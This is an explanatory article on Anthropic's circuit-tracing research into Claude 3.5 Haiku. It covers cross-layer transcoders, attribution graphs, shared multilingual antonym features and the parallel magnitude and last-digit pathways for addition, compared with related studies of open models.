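# Jack Lindsey's findings on multilingual circuits and arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku

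## How the researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a large language model, in October 2024 as the lightweight model in its Claude family. On 27 March 2025 the company's interpretability team, which studies how such models work internally, published two papers together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced Haiku's internal steps on tasks ranging from rhyming couplets to medical diagnosis. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports tests of it. Both papers have the same 27 authors, with Jack Lindsey as lead contributor to the first and Emmanuel Ameisen as first author of the second.

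The team found that Haiku used largely the same internal parts to find the opposite of a word in English, French and Chinese. When Haiku added two-digit numbers, some parts estimated the size of the sum while others worked out its last digit, but Haiku then explained its answer using the school method of carrying the one. The basic analysis of addition comes from Ameisen and colleagues, and "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" extends it.

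### Tokens, layers and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs one more, then runs again with the new token added to the end. Each run is called a forward pass. At each token's position, the model holds a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the model can use a word near the start of a question when it processes the end. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons, which become more or less active depending on their input.

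Studying a model one neuron at a time, by checking which text activates each neuron, tends to fail because a typical neuron is active for several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

The team therefore looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often stand for concepts people can recognise, such as "small" or "ends in 5". To label a feature, a researcher reads passages that activate it and decides what they have in common. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

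### From transcoder to diagram

To find the features, the team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers. The CLT has its own features at every layer. Each one takes its input from the model's numbers at that layer, and it can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer. Training pulls in two directions. The reconstruction should be close, which the team measured by the squared error summed over all layers, and few features should be active at once. For the second aim each feature incurs a penalty of

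λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is how active the feature is, ‖W‖ is the length of the vector that holds all its output weights, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. The team aimed for a number of active features in the low hundreds at any one position.

The researchers build the replacement model by substituting the CLT for the MLP layers, but the result only roughly matches the original. On a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the team had left out the easy ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the CLT's output and that of the MLP layers. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run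 and hold them fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

Freezing the attention patterns also makes it simple to calculate how features influence each other. The direct effect of one feature on another is the activity of the first multiplied by a fixed weight, and the total input to any feature is the sum of the effects that reach it. The researchers can draw these effects as an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs.

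Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows that matter most for the output, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Finally, a researcher merges related features by hand into supernodes, such as one for everything to do with Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call the resulting diagrams in the papers "subjectively determined simplifications".

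### Testing a diagram on the real model

In the researchers' introductory example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips Texas.

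The graph comes from the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the team carried out interventions, in which they suppressed, strengthened or swapped features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

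The swap is the strongest of these tests. Suppressing features can spoil an answer for many reasons, but it is hard to see why the model would produce the capital of California unless the state was an intermediate step. For some swaps, the team had to insert the new features more strongly, mainly when those features represented something other than a US state.

Some interventions test the graph less than they appear to. Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered values fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer has to agree with the graph. They acknowledge this problem and give most weight to changes in the model's output, which it doesn't affect. They also settled their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects, so they could not change them to fit the results.

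### How far the method can be trusted

The attribution graphs gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the researchers chose the published cases from these successes. Lindsey and colleagues describe the cases as existence proofs, meaning they show that a mechanism operates on certain prompts but not how common it is elsewhere. They say that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

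The CLT also reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly. The largest one for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so by that measure its features miss about a fifth of what the MLP layers put out. The missing part goes into the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the original model and the replacement respond when disturbed. The results broadly agreed with the graphs, but the discrepancies compound from layer to layer, which makes long chains of arrows less trustworthy than short ones.

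The method also doesn't explain attention patterns. It copies them from the model, so researchers can trace what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this when their 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for an invented name, the National Digital Analytics Group, given the initial N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it mostly affected where attention went, which the graph leaves out.

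The most serious doubt is whether the graph shows the model's own steps. Lindsey and colleagues conceded from the start that an effect passing through several features in the graph may not exist in the underlying model, a problem they call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They also expected something better to eventually replace CLTs.

Later critics have argued that a CLT can skip steps that the model takes. Suppose features A produce features B, which produce features C at a later layer. Because a CLT feature can contribute to every later layer, the CLT can learn to produce C directly from A, leaving out B.

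The critics built a tiny two-layer network by hand to show this happening. It takes four yes-or-no inputs and determines whether the first two differ from each other and the last two also differ. The first layer makes the comparisons and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. The real network can't produce a final answer without the one neuron in its second layer.

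The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of a single vector containing all of a feature's output weights, and that length grows only with the square root of the number of layers the feature contributes to. A feature that contributes equally to nine layers has a vector three times as long as a feature that contributes to one. Nine separate features would cost nine times as much. (The tanh in the formula makes the shared feature cheaper still.)

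Evidence from real language models is thinner, because nobody has a known-correct account of their internal steps to check against. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the critics' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. A transcoder without the cross-layer connections did not show this imbalance. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, and a lookup table that works for 16 inputs may not work for the variety of text a language model processes. The bias could still matter for the addition result, because lookup tables are part of the team's account. Interventions that change Haiku's answer in a specific, predicted way are better evidence for that account than the shape of the graph.

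A more radical objection is that the second network was never needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard evidence for superposition. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata finds that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, but presents all of this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, much of the 2025 method would still be usable. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that researchers can learn something useful from attribution graphs built from raw MLP neurons.

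### What came after

The team has since added a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words that an internal state tends, on average across contexts, to make the model say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper with Lindsey as corresponding author. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each number in one list changes each number in another, and the J-lens averages these tables over many token positions. To read a state at some layer, researchers multiply it by the averaged table and then apply the model's own final steps, which turn the result into scores for words (*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*). Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, fitted separate Jacobians to clusters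 of similar states and largely discarded the clusters that gave poor readings.

The team's aims have also changed. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long sought to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons included that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that real cases of misbehaviour now need investigating.

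## The same question in English, French and Chinese

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which ends with an open quotation mark, so the next token should be the answer. Haiku continued with "grand".

The attribution graphs mostly support the view that the model turns the words into concepts shared by all three languages, finds the opposite among those concepts, and then chooses a word in the right language. The language-specific parts are near the input and the output. If the model instead had separate machinery for each language, what it had learned about opposites in English would be no help in Chinese.

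### From "petit" to "grand"

The researchers divide the task into an operation (finding the antonym, or opposite), an operand (the word "small") and an output language.

In the French prompt, the word "contraire" specifies the operation. It is split into more than one token, so early features put the pieces back together and activate features for the general idea of an opposite. In the middle layers, a group of antonym features then activates at the prompt's last position, the open quotation mark. These features typically activate just before the model names the opposite of a recent adjective.

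The operand comes from "petit", where early features represent the word's connection with size and feed into features for "large". In the first few layers at the last position, other features track which language the text is in. Some activate on an opening quotation mark in French, others on the beginning of a French document. The "large" and French features together promote "grand". On the Chinese prompt, the "large" features combine with Chinese features instead.

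The team calls the middle features language-independent because passages in many languages activate them, and because 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active on all three prompts. However, a feature can be active without mattering much to the answer, and only 10 of the 27 survived pruning in all three graphs. The three circuits therefore match better group by group than feature by feature. The 27 features also come from groups that researchers had already considered multilingual, so the count doesn't measure how much of Haiku's whole computation the languages share.

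### Swapping one part at a time

If the three parts are separate, the team should be able to change one without changing the other two. They tried this for each part.

The researchers first changed the operation from antonym to synonym. The English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "* activates a cluster of synonym features at about the same depth as the antonym features. On each of the three original prompts, they suppressed the antonym features and inserted the synonym features in their place. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features weakened, as the graph predicted. Features upstream of the change necessarily stayed the same, because a change can't travel backwards through the layers.

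For this swap, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activity on the synonym prompt, a strength they call unnatural. Even so, such a specific change in the answer is unlikely to be an accident, as with the swap of Texas for California. The new answer became more likely than the original at about four times the activity, and this threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if a single mechanism serves them all.

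The directions that activate the synonym and antonym features all overlap positively in the model's internal space, and the directions these features write to are at most slightly opposed. This is rather odd, because finding a synonym and finding an antonym are opposite tasks, so one might expect their features to point in opposite directions. Haiku seems to represent the two tasks as related rather than as two ends of one scale.

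To change the operand, the researchers replaced the size features on the token "small", "petit" or "小" with heat features from an English prompt about "hot". Many features seemed to respond simply to the words "small" and "hot", so they used the graph to choose those with the most influence on the answer. Haiku answered with an opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt.

In the last swap, the team replaced the early language features of one prompt with those of another language. Haiku still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

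The features inserted in the first two swaps came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. If French had its own antonym machinery, the English synonym features should have done nothing on the French prompt, or perhaps have pushed Haiku towards an English word. The swaps show that the rest of the French and Chinese circuits can use these features. That is much stronger evidence of sharing than the count of 20 out of 27, which shows only that the same features are present.

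The control of output language may be less simple than the third swap suggests. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small multilingual models and then CLTs on them. They found similar early features after quotation marks, for example on a prompt asking for the opposite of "men", but did not find them consistently elsewhere. In their models, the choice of language depended mainly on a small set of features in the last layers, some of which were active on more than half of all tokens in their language. Swapping these for another language's features moved that language's word up the ranking, but to make it the top answer they usually had to change further features or try several strengths. The antonym prompts all end with an open quotation mark, which may be a convenient place to find early language features.

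### The step that runs through attention

The 2025 graphs showed "small" features feeding into "large" features, but not how the antonym features caused this. The antonym features act largely by changing where the model attends, which the graphs leave out. Lindsey and colleagues called the case a kind of "counterexample" to their approach. An attention layer consists of many heads, each with its own pattern of attention, and they suspected that some of Haiku's were "opposite heads", which would pick up a concept at one position and deliver its opposite at another.

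Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method that could look inside this step. A head assigns each pair of positions a score, which it computes from the state at the receiving position (the query) and the state at the position it might take information from (the key). If both states are sums of features, the score breaks up into one term for each pair of features:

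score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activity and direction of feature i at the query position, bⱼ and gⱼ are the activity and direction of feature j at the key position, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. The team calls these terms QK attributions, after "query" and "key". They also calculated how much each head contributed to each arrow in the graph.

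To do this, they had to replace the CLT in these graphs with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild the model's state at each layer from a few active features. With these autoencoders, effects passing through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so a graph may hold only for the exact prompt.

On the French prompt, a limited set of attention heads produced the change from "small" to "large". Their attention depended partly on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, "grand" became much less likely, and "petit" and loose synonyms such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak) became more likely. Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

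The later method recovers much of the missing step. It identifies the heads involved and some of the reasons they attend to the adjective, and the intervention supports this explanation. It doesn't fully explain how the scores affect attention, because attention to one position also depends on the scores at other positions, and the method has no automatic way to find the terms that kept those other scores low. The test used only the French prompt, so it can't show that the same heads play this role in English and Chinese.

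A further question is how a head turns "small" into "large" once it has attended to the right word. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an answer for one head in Pythia-1b, a small open model. The head uses a matrix to transform the information it carries. The directions that this matrix affects most strongly have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the head reverses them. The post hypothesizes that this reversal produces the opposite meaning. Pythia-1b is very different from Haiku, so this is only a possible parallel.

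### Translated paragraphs

One question about one adjective is narrow evidence for a claim about languages in general. Lindsey and colleagues looked at a few other simple prompts and again found that the same important features performed the central step in each language, even though the translated versions of each prompt shared no tokens. They then ran a broader test that didn't require attribution graphs.

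They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in the text. Then, for each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in either text

Suppose 300 features in some layer are active on the English version and 300 on the French, with 150 active on both. The two texts activate 450 different features in total, so the overlap is 150/450, or one third. Some features are active on almost any paragraph, so part of this overlap does not depend on meaning. The team therefore calculated the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

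Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while translations shared far more features in the middle layers. This fits the results from the antonym prompts and an older idea about language models, that the early layers assemble tokens into concepts and the last layers turn concepts back into tokens.

Haiku also showed more overlap than a smaller, less capable model. The difference was especially noticeable between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. The researchers suggest that more capable models have more shared representations. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, though, and each needed its own transcoder, so some of the difference could come from the transcoders.

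The overlap figures may be too low, because a transcoder sometimes splits one concept into several narrow features. If it learned one feature for "large" in French and another in Chinese, the measure would miss a concept that the model shares between the two languages. The figures could also be too high if Claude's translations follow the original more closely than a human translator's would.

### Does the model think in English?

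The swaps and the overlap test show that the languages share something, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation, that Haiku translates every question into English, finds the answer and translates it back. If it did, the middle layers would contain the same features whatever the language of the prompt, and features taken from an English prompt would work on a French one.

Researchers had already disagreed about how much language models rely on English internally. Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its state at an earlier layer to show which words that state makes most likely. On non-English text, English words appeared in the middle layers before words in the target language. Schut and colleagues (2025) reported a bias towards English-like representations whatever the input language. Lindsey and colleagues read Wendler's result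 as an intermediate position, in which representations are shared but lie closest to English, and Schut's as evidence of a stronger bias towards English. Harrasse and colleagues classed both papers as supporting the view that models rely on English.

Lindsey's team took the middle position that Haiku's features are genuinely multilingual but English is the default output. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. Output in other languages depends more on extra features that each promote a particular word in a particular language.

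The English quotation-mark features fit this too. They mainly suppress features that would otherwise steer the answer away from English, and do little to promote the English word directly. One of these suppressed features promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and makes it less likely in other languages, English most of all. An English prompt therefore works mostly by stopping other languages from interfering, whereas a French prompt has to push the answer towards French.

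The team wondered whether a model trained on a more even mix of languages would have such a default. The models that Harrasse and colleagues trained bear on this directly. The main ones had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and they learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. To measure how multilingual a feature is, the researchers counted the text sequences in each language that activated it and calculated the entropy of the result:

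H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is the share of those sequences that are in language l. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five gets the maximum, which the researchers rescaled to 1. They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often. The average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model from Meta, showed the same pattern.

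They also trained a model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, leaving out English. Its scores rose and fell in the same way, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. English can't be the common language of a model that has seen hardly any, so this is good evidence that shared features don't require it. The researchers go further and call the shared space a property of the architecture, which seems premature. Their four-layer models didn't show the pattern. They attribute this to size, but they also trained those models on a different dataset of simple children's stories.

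The result doesn't show what happens when English dominates the training data, as it does for many commercial models. The researchers acknowledge that such models may still lean towards English, and some of their measurements suggest they do. As the share of English grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. Dominant languages also needed fewer of the highly active language features near the output, as one would expect if English is the default.

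Gurnee and colleagues have the best recent evidence for the English side. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and larger model than Haiku, for the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese, and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, as well as the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, the Chinese for "long". They conclude that the model "in some sense" thinks in English and separately tracks the language it must translate into.

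Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the 2025 account, both of which have Lindsey as a senior author, may come from the J-lens itself. It has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so even a concept of largeness that belonged to no language would have to appear under some word. The word depends on the thousand sample texts behind the average. If most of them are in English, as is likely for a sample meant to resemble training data, the word will usually be "big". Lindsey's team had already found that multilingual features connect most strongly to English words, so the same reading follows from their account.

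The swap is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model uses whatever the direction labelled "big" represents. But it can't show that the direction represents an English word, because replacing a shared concept of "big" with a shared concept of "long" should also make the model say 长.

The J-lens covers only a small part of the model's activity, but that part can have a large effect. The part that a few J-lens words can describe never accounts for more than 10% of the variation, so most of the activity on the Chinese prompt has no English label. Gurnee and colleagues tested questions that need an unstated intermediate step. When they swapped only the part of the intermediate concept that the J-lens could describe, the answer changed to match in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

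The same paper also contains evidence for shared concepts. Some transcoder features translate into French. The researchers applied the J-lens to the input side of one such feature and found that it responds to "water", "água", "eau" and similar words in other languages, together with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". Its output side promotes "eau". Other features do the same for "love" and "game". Their inputs combine a concept with a language, much as in Haiku's antonym circuit, and the concept appears in several languages at once.

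On balance, all of these results fit the idea that concepts are shared across languages with a lean towards English. Full translation into English fits the translation features awkwardly and the model trained without English badly. Ambiguous words could test this more sharply. In English, "light" is the opposite of both "heavy" and "dark", but the French "léger" mainly means not heavy. If a model translated "léger" into "light", asking it in French for the opposite of "léger" should also activate features for darkness.

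## How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a single forward pass. Its attribution graph shows some features estimating the size of the sum while others work out its last digit, and 95 is the only number that fits both results. The graph doesn't show the right-to-left sequence taught in school, where you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9.

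Ameisen and colleagues traced this addition on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They included "calc:" because their 18-layer research model adds much better with the prefix. Haiku doesn't need it, but using the same prompt let them compare the two models. They found the same structure in both, with clearer patterns in Haiku.

### Operand plots

Researchers can check how a feature responds to every two-digit addition problem, so they don't have to label it from sample passages. The team ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", covering all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was on the equals sign. They plotted each feature's activity on a 100-by-100 grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. These operand plots follow similar ones for single neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024).

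The shape of a plot shows what the feature responds to. If only one of the two numbers matters, the plot has horizontal or vertical stripes. A feature for an exact sum gives a diagonal line, because pairs with the same sum, such as 36+59 and 37+58, lie on the same diagonal. A feature for an approximate sum gives a broader band. A feature that depends on both last digits gives a pattern of dots that repeats every ten numbers.

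The team sorted the features into three main types. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, for example when it is near 57 or ends in 9. Lookup-table features respond to a combination of the two numbers. "Sum" features respond to a property of the result, whichever numbers produced it.

### Two pathways to 95

In the magnitude pathway, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a lookup-table feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The lookup-table feature then feeds into a feature for sums near 92. These labels are approximate, so 36 and 60 can lead to 92.

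In the last-digit pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed into a lookup-table feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this part resembles what many people do, since the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers.

The sum is therefore near 92 and ends in 5. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

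This works for other sums too. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so at most one can be less than 5 away from the estimate. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry because the estimate already includes it. Adding only the tens of 36 and 59 gives 80, but adding their approximate sizes gives something in the nineties. But the estimate has to be fairly good. If it had been 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

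The "near 92" features raise the scores of outputs around 92, and the "ends in 5" features raise the scores of those that end in 5. Both raise the score of 95, so Haiku arrives at it without applying an explicit rule for choosing the nearest number. Haiku also has a feature, late in the process, for sums whose last two digits are 95.

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three paths by their precision. One computes the exact last digit, another a moderately precise estimate of the sum, and the third a rougher estimate. The usual account of two pathways is a simplification that groups both estimates into one magnitude pathway.

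### Why the model needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for a feature to read both numbers and detect their sum directly. Ameisen and colleagues show why this can't work in one step. A neuron or CLT feature adds up the contributions from its inputs and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature is meant to detect every sum of 5. It should be active for 1+4 and 2+3 but not for 1+3 or 2+4. Let f(x, y) be the total that the feature receives for the numbers x and y. Each number makes its own contribution, so

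f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions, from 1 and 2 as the first number and from 3 and 4 as the second. If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The team calls this the parallelogram constraint.

A lookup-table feature responds to one combination of numbers, and its threshold can be high enough that it activates only when both are present. A later "sum" feature can then take input from several of these features.

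The parallelogram constraint also applies to Haiku's own neurons, so Haiku must have some intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum. This matters because a CLT may be biased towards lookup tables that the original model doesn't have. Haiku's intermediate step may not look exactly like the one in the graph.

### Suppressing one digit

To test the graph, the team set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the last-digit features of either input number weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway and left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs had the reverse effect. This is good evidence that the two pathways are largely separate.

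The changes in Haiku's answer are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 could have come from adding 9 to itself, since 9+9 is 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6+6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about such "numerology".

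Features never have negative values in normal operation, so this kind of suppression does more than remove a digit. It may push the model towards another digit for reasons unrelated to addition. In both cases the answer stayed in the nineties, which is evidence that the pathways are separate, although the last digit of 91 remains unexplained.

Suppressing the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the model still had its estimate of the sum but had lost the last digit.

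To look beyond this one prompt, the team calculated the fixed weights between features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, and could interpret most of the connections. They followed the same order, from "add" features through lookup-table features to "sum" features. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the very last layers. Some had little to do with addition, including one that promoted "simple numbers", such as small numbers, multiples of 100, and 360.

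### The same features outside arithmetic

The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like an addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where Haiku had to predict the minute an observation ended. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so the model predicted minute 45.

Academic citations were a more common case. One citation, "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", gives the journal, volume, page and year. *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contained five recognisable features from the simple addition problems. They combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

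The researchers then replaced the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. 9+9 ends in 8, so the year should too, and Haiku's answer did change from 1995 to 1998. Like the Texas swap, this is a better test than suppressing features. It also shows that Haiku uses the same feature for citations, not just that the feature is active there. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, and which numbers to add, is still unknown.

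Haiku can also use its lookup-table features when a sum is only one step in a longer calculation. It completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, for which it first needs 9. The "4 + 5" features promote 9 as an output by default. When features for the type of expression indicate that more steps remain, the "4 + 5" features also activate later features that use 9 in the multiplication.

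Gurnee and colleagues later used the J-lens to follow a longer calculation in Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and larger model. The prompt was "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", whose steps give 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers appeared in the J-lens in roughly the first third of the layers. All three then began to rise in its ranking together. The number 21 reached the top about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Experiments that changed the model's internal states at different depths confirmed this order.

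The J-lens shows when each result becomes available for the model to output, but not how the model computed 21 from 4 and 17. In other tests by the same team, swapping one number word's J-lens direction for another's often failed to change the answer as expected. The team suggests that the model may compute with small numbers in a form the J-lens doesn't capture.

### Rules, circles or both

Other researchers have studied addition in open models. They agree with the Haiku team that models compute several partial results in parallel and then combine them, but they disagree about how organised the process is.

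Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule that a single neuron carries out. For the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. No neuron determines the answer alone. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do arithmetic well, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a type of heuristic. Removing all neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that type applies to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Some accuracy remained because each problem relies on several types.

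Ameisen and colleagues found much the same rules in Haiku's features, but they also traced how the rules feed into one another, with lookup-table features between the inputs and the sums. "Bag" is therefore a rather loose description, at least for Haiku.

A more mathematical account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a with a line and four circles, which together form a kind of helix:

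a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is how many numbers make one full turn of the circle. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which points to 5. On the circle of 100, the two angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. If the model can determine that angle only roughly, the circles with a smaller T help distinguish 95 from nearby numbers.

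This "Clock" account has a lot in common with the two pathways in Haiku. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 100 gives the approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method. But some of Haiku's important features, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, don't fit the circles.

The main gap in the Clock account is how the model performs the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that certain layers of GPT-J receive the helices of the two numbers and produce the helix of their sum, but they couldn't isolate the mechanism. They suspected that the model uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). They also accepted that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

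Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, partly reconciled the two accounts. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP layer, that perform much of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons follows a simple repeating rule, much like the heuristics, and the neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on the matching circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the answer. The rules may therefore produce the circles by acting together.

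Llama's neurons also differ from those in the parallelogram argument. Each Llama neuron multiplies two totals, so it can respond to a combination that a neuron with a single total can't. In questions about dates and times, each total responded to one number in many of the 28 neurons. In plain addition, both totals responded to both numbers, so it remains unclear exactly how the neurons combine them.

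Like Haiku, Llama reuses its addition neurons. Asked what month is six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of its internal state into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14 and never named a month. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum.

### What happens to the carry

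The accounts differ most over the tens digit. In Haiku, it comes from the estimate of the whole sum. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, instead found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in two Llama 3 models and OLMo 2 7B. While a model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with that from 261 + 512 = 773. The prediction moved towards 573, which differs from 578 only in the last digit. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

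These groups are large, together containing on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer that the researchers examined in Llama 3 8B. The main experiments also left out all problems with a carry, where working digit by digit is not enough. For 36+59, a tens group working alone would give 8 instead of 9.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the units neurons activity from a problem that does need a carry, 347 + 415. The model favoured 572, the answer without the carry, over 582. They concluded that the carry probably comes from elsewhere in the model. A magnitude pathway like Haiku's could supply it, but their experiments didn't test this. They also suggested that some heuristics are parts of digit groups. For instance, a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9.

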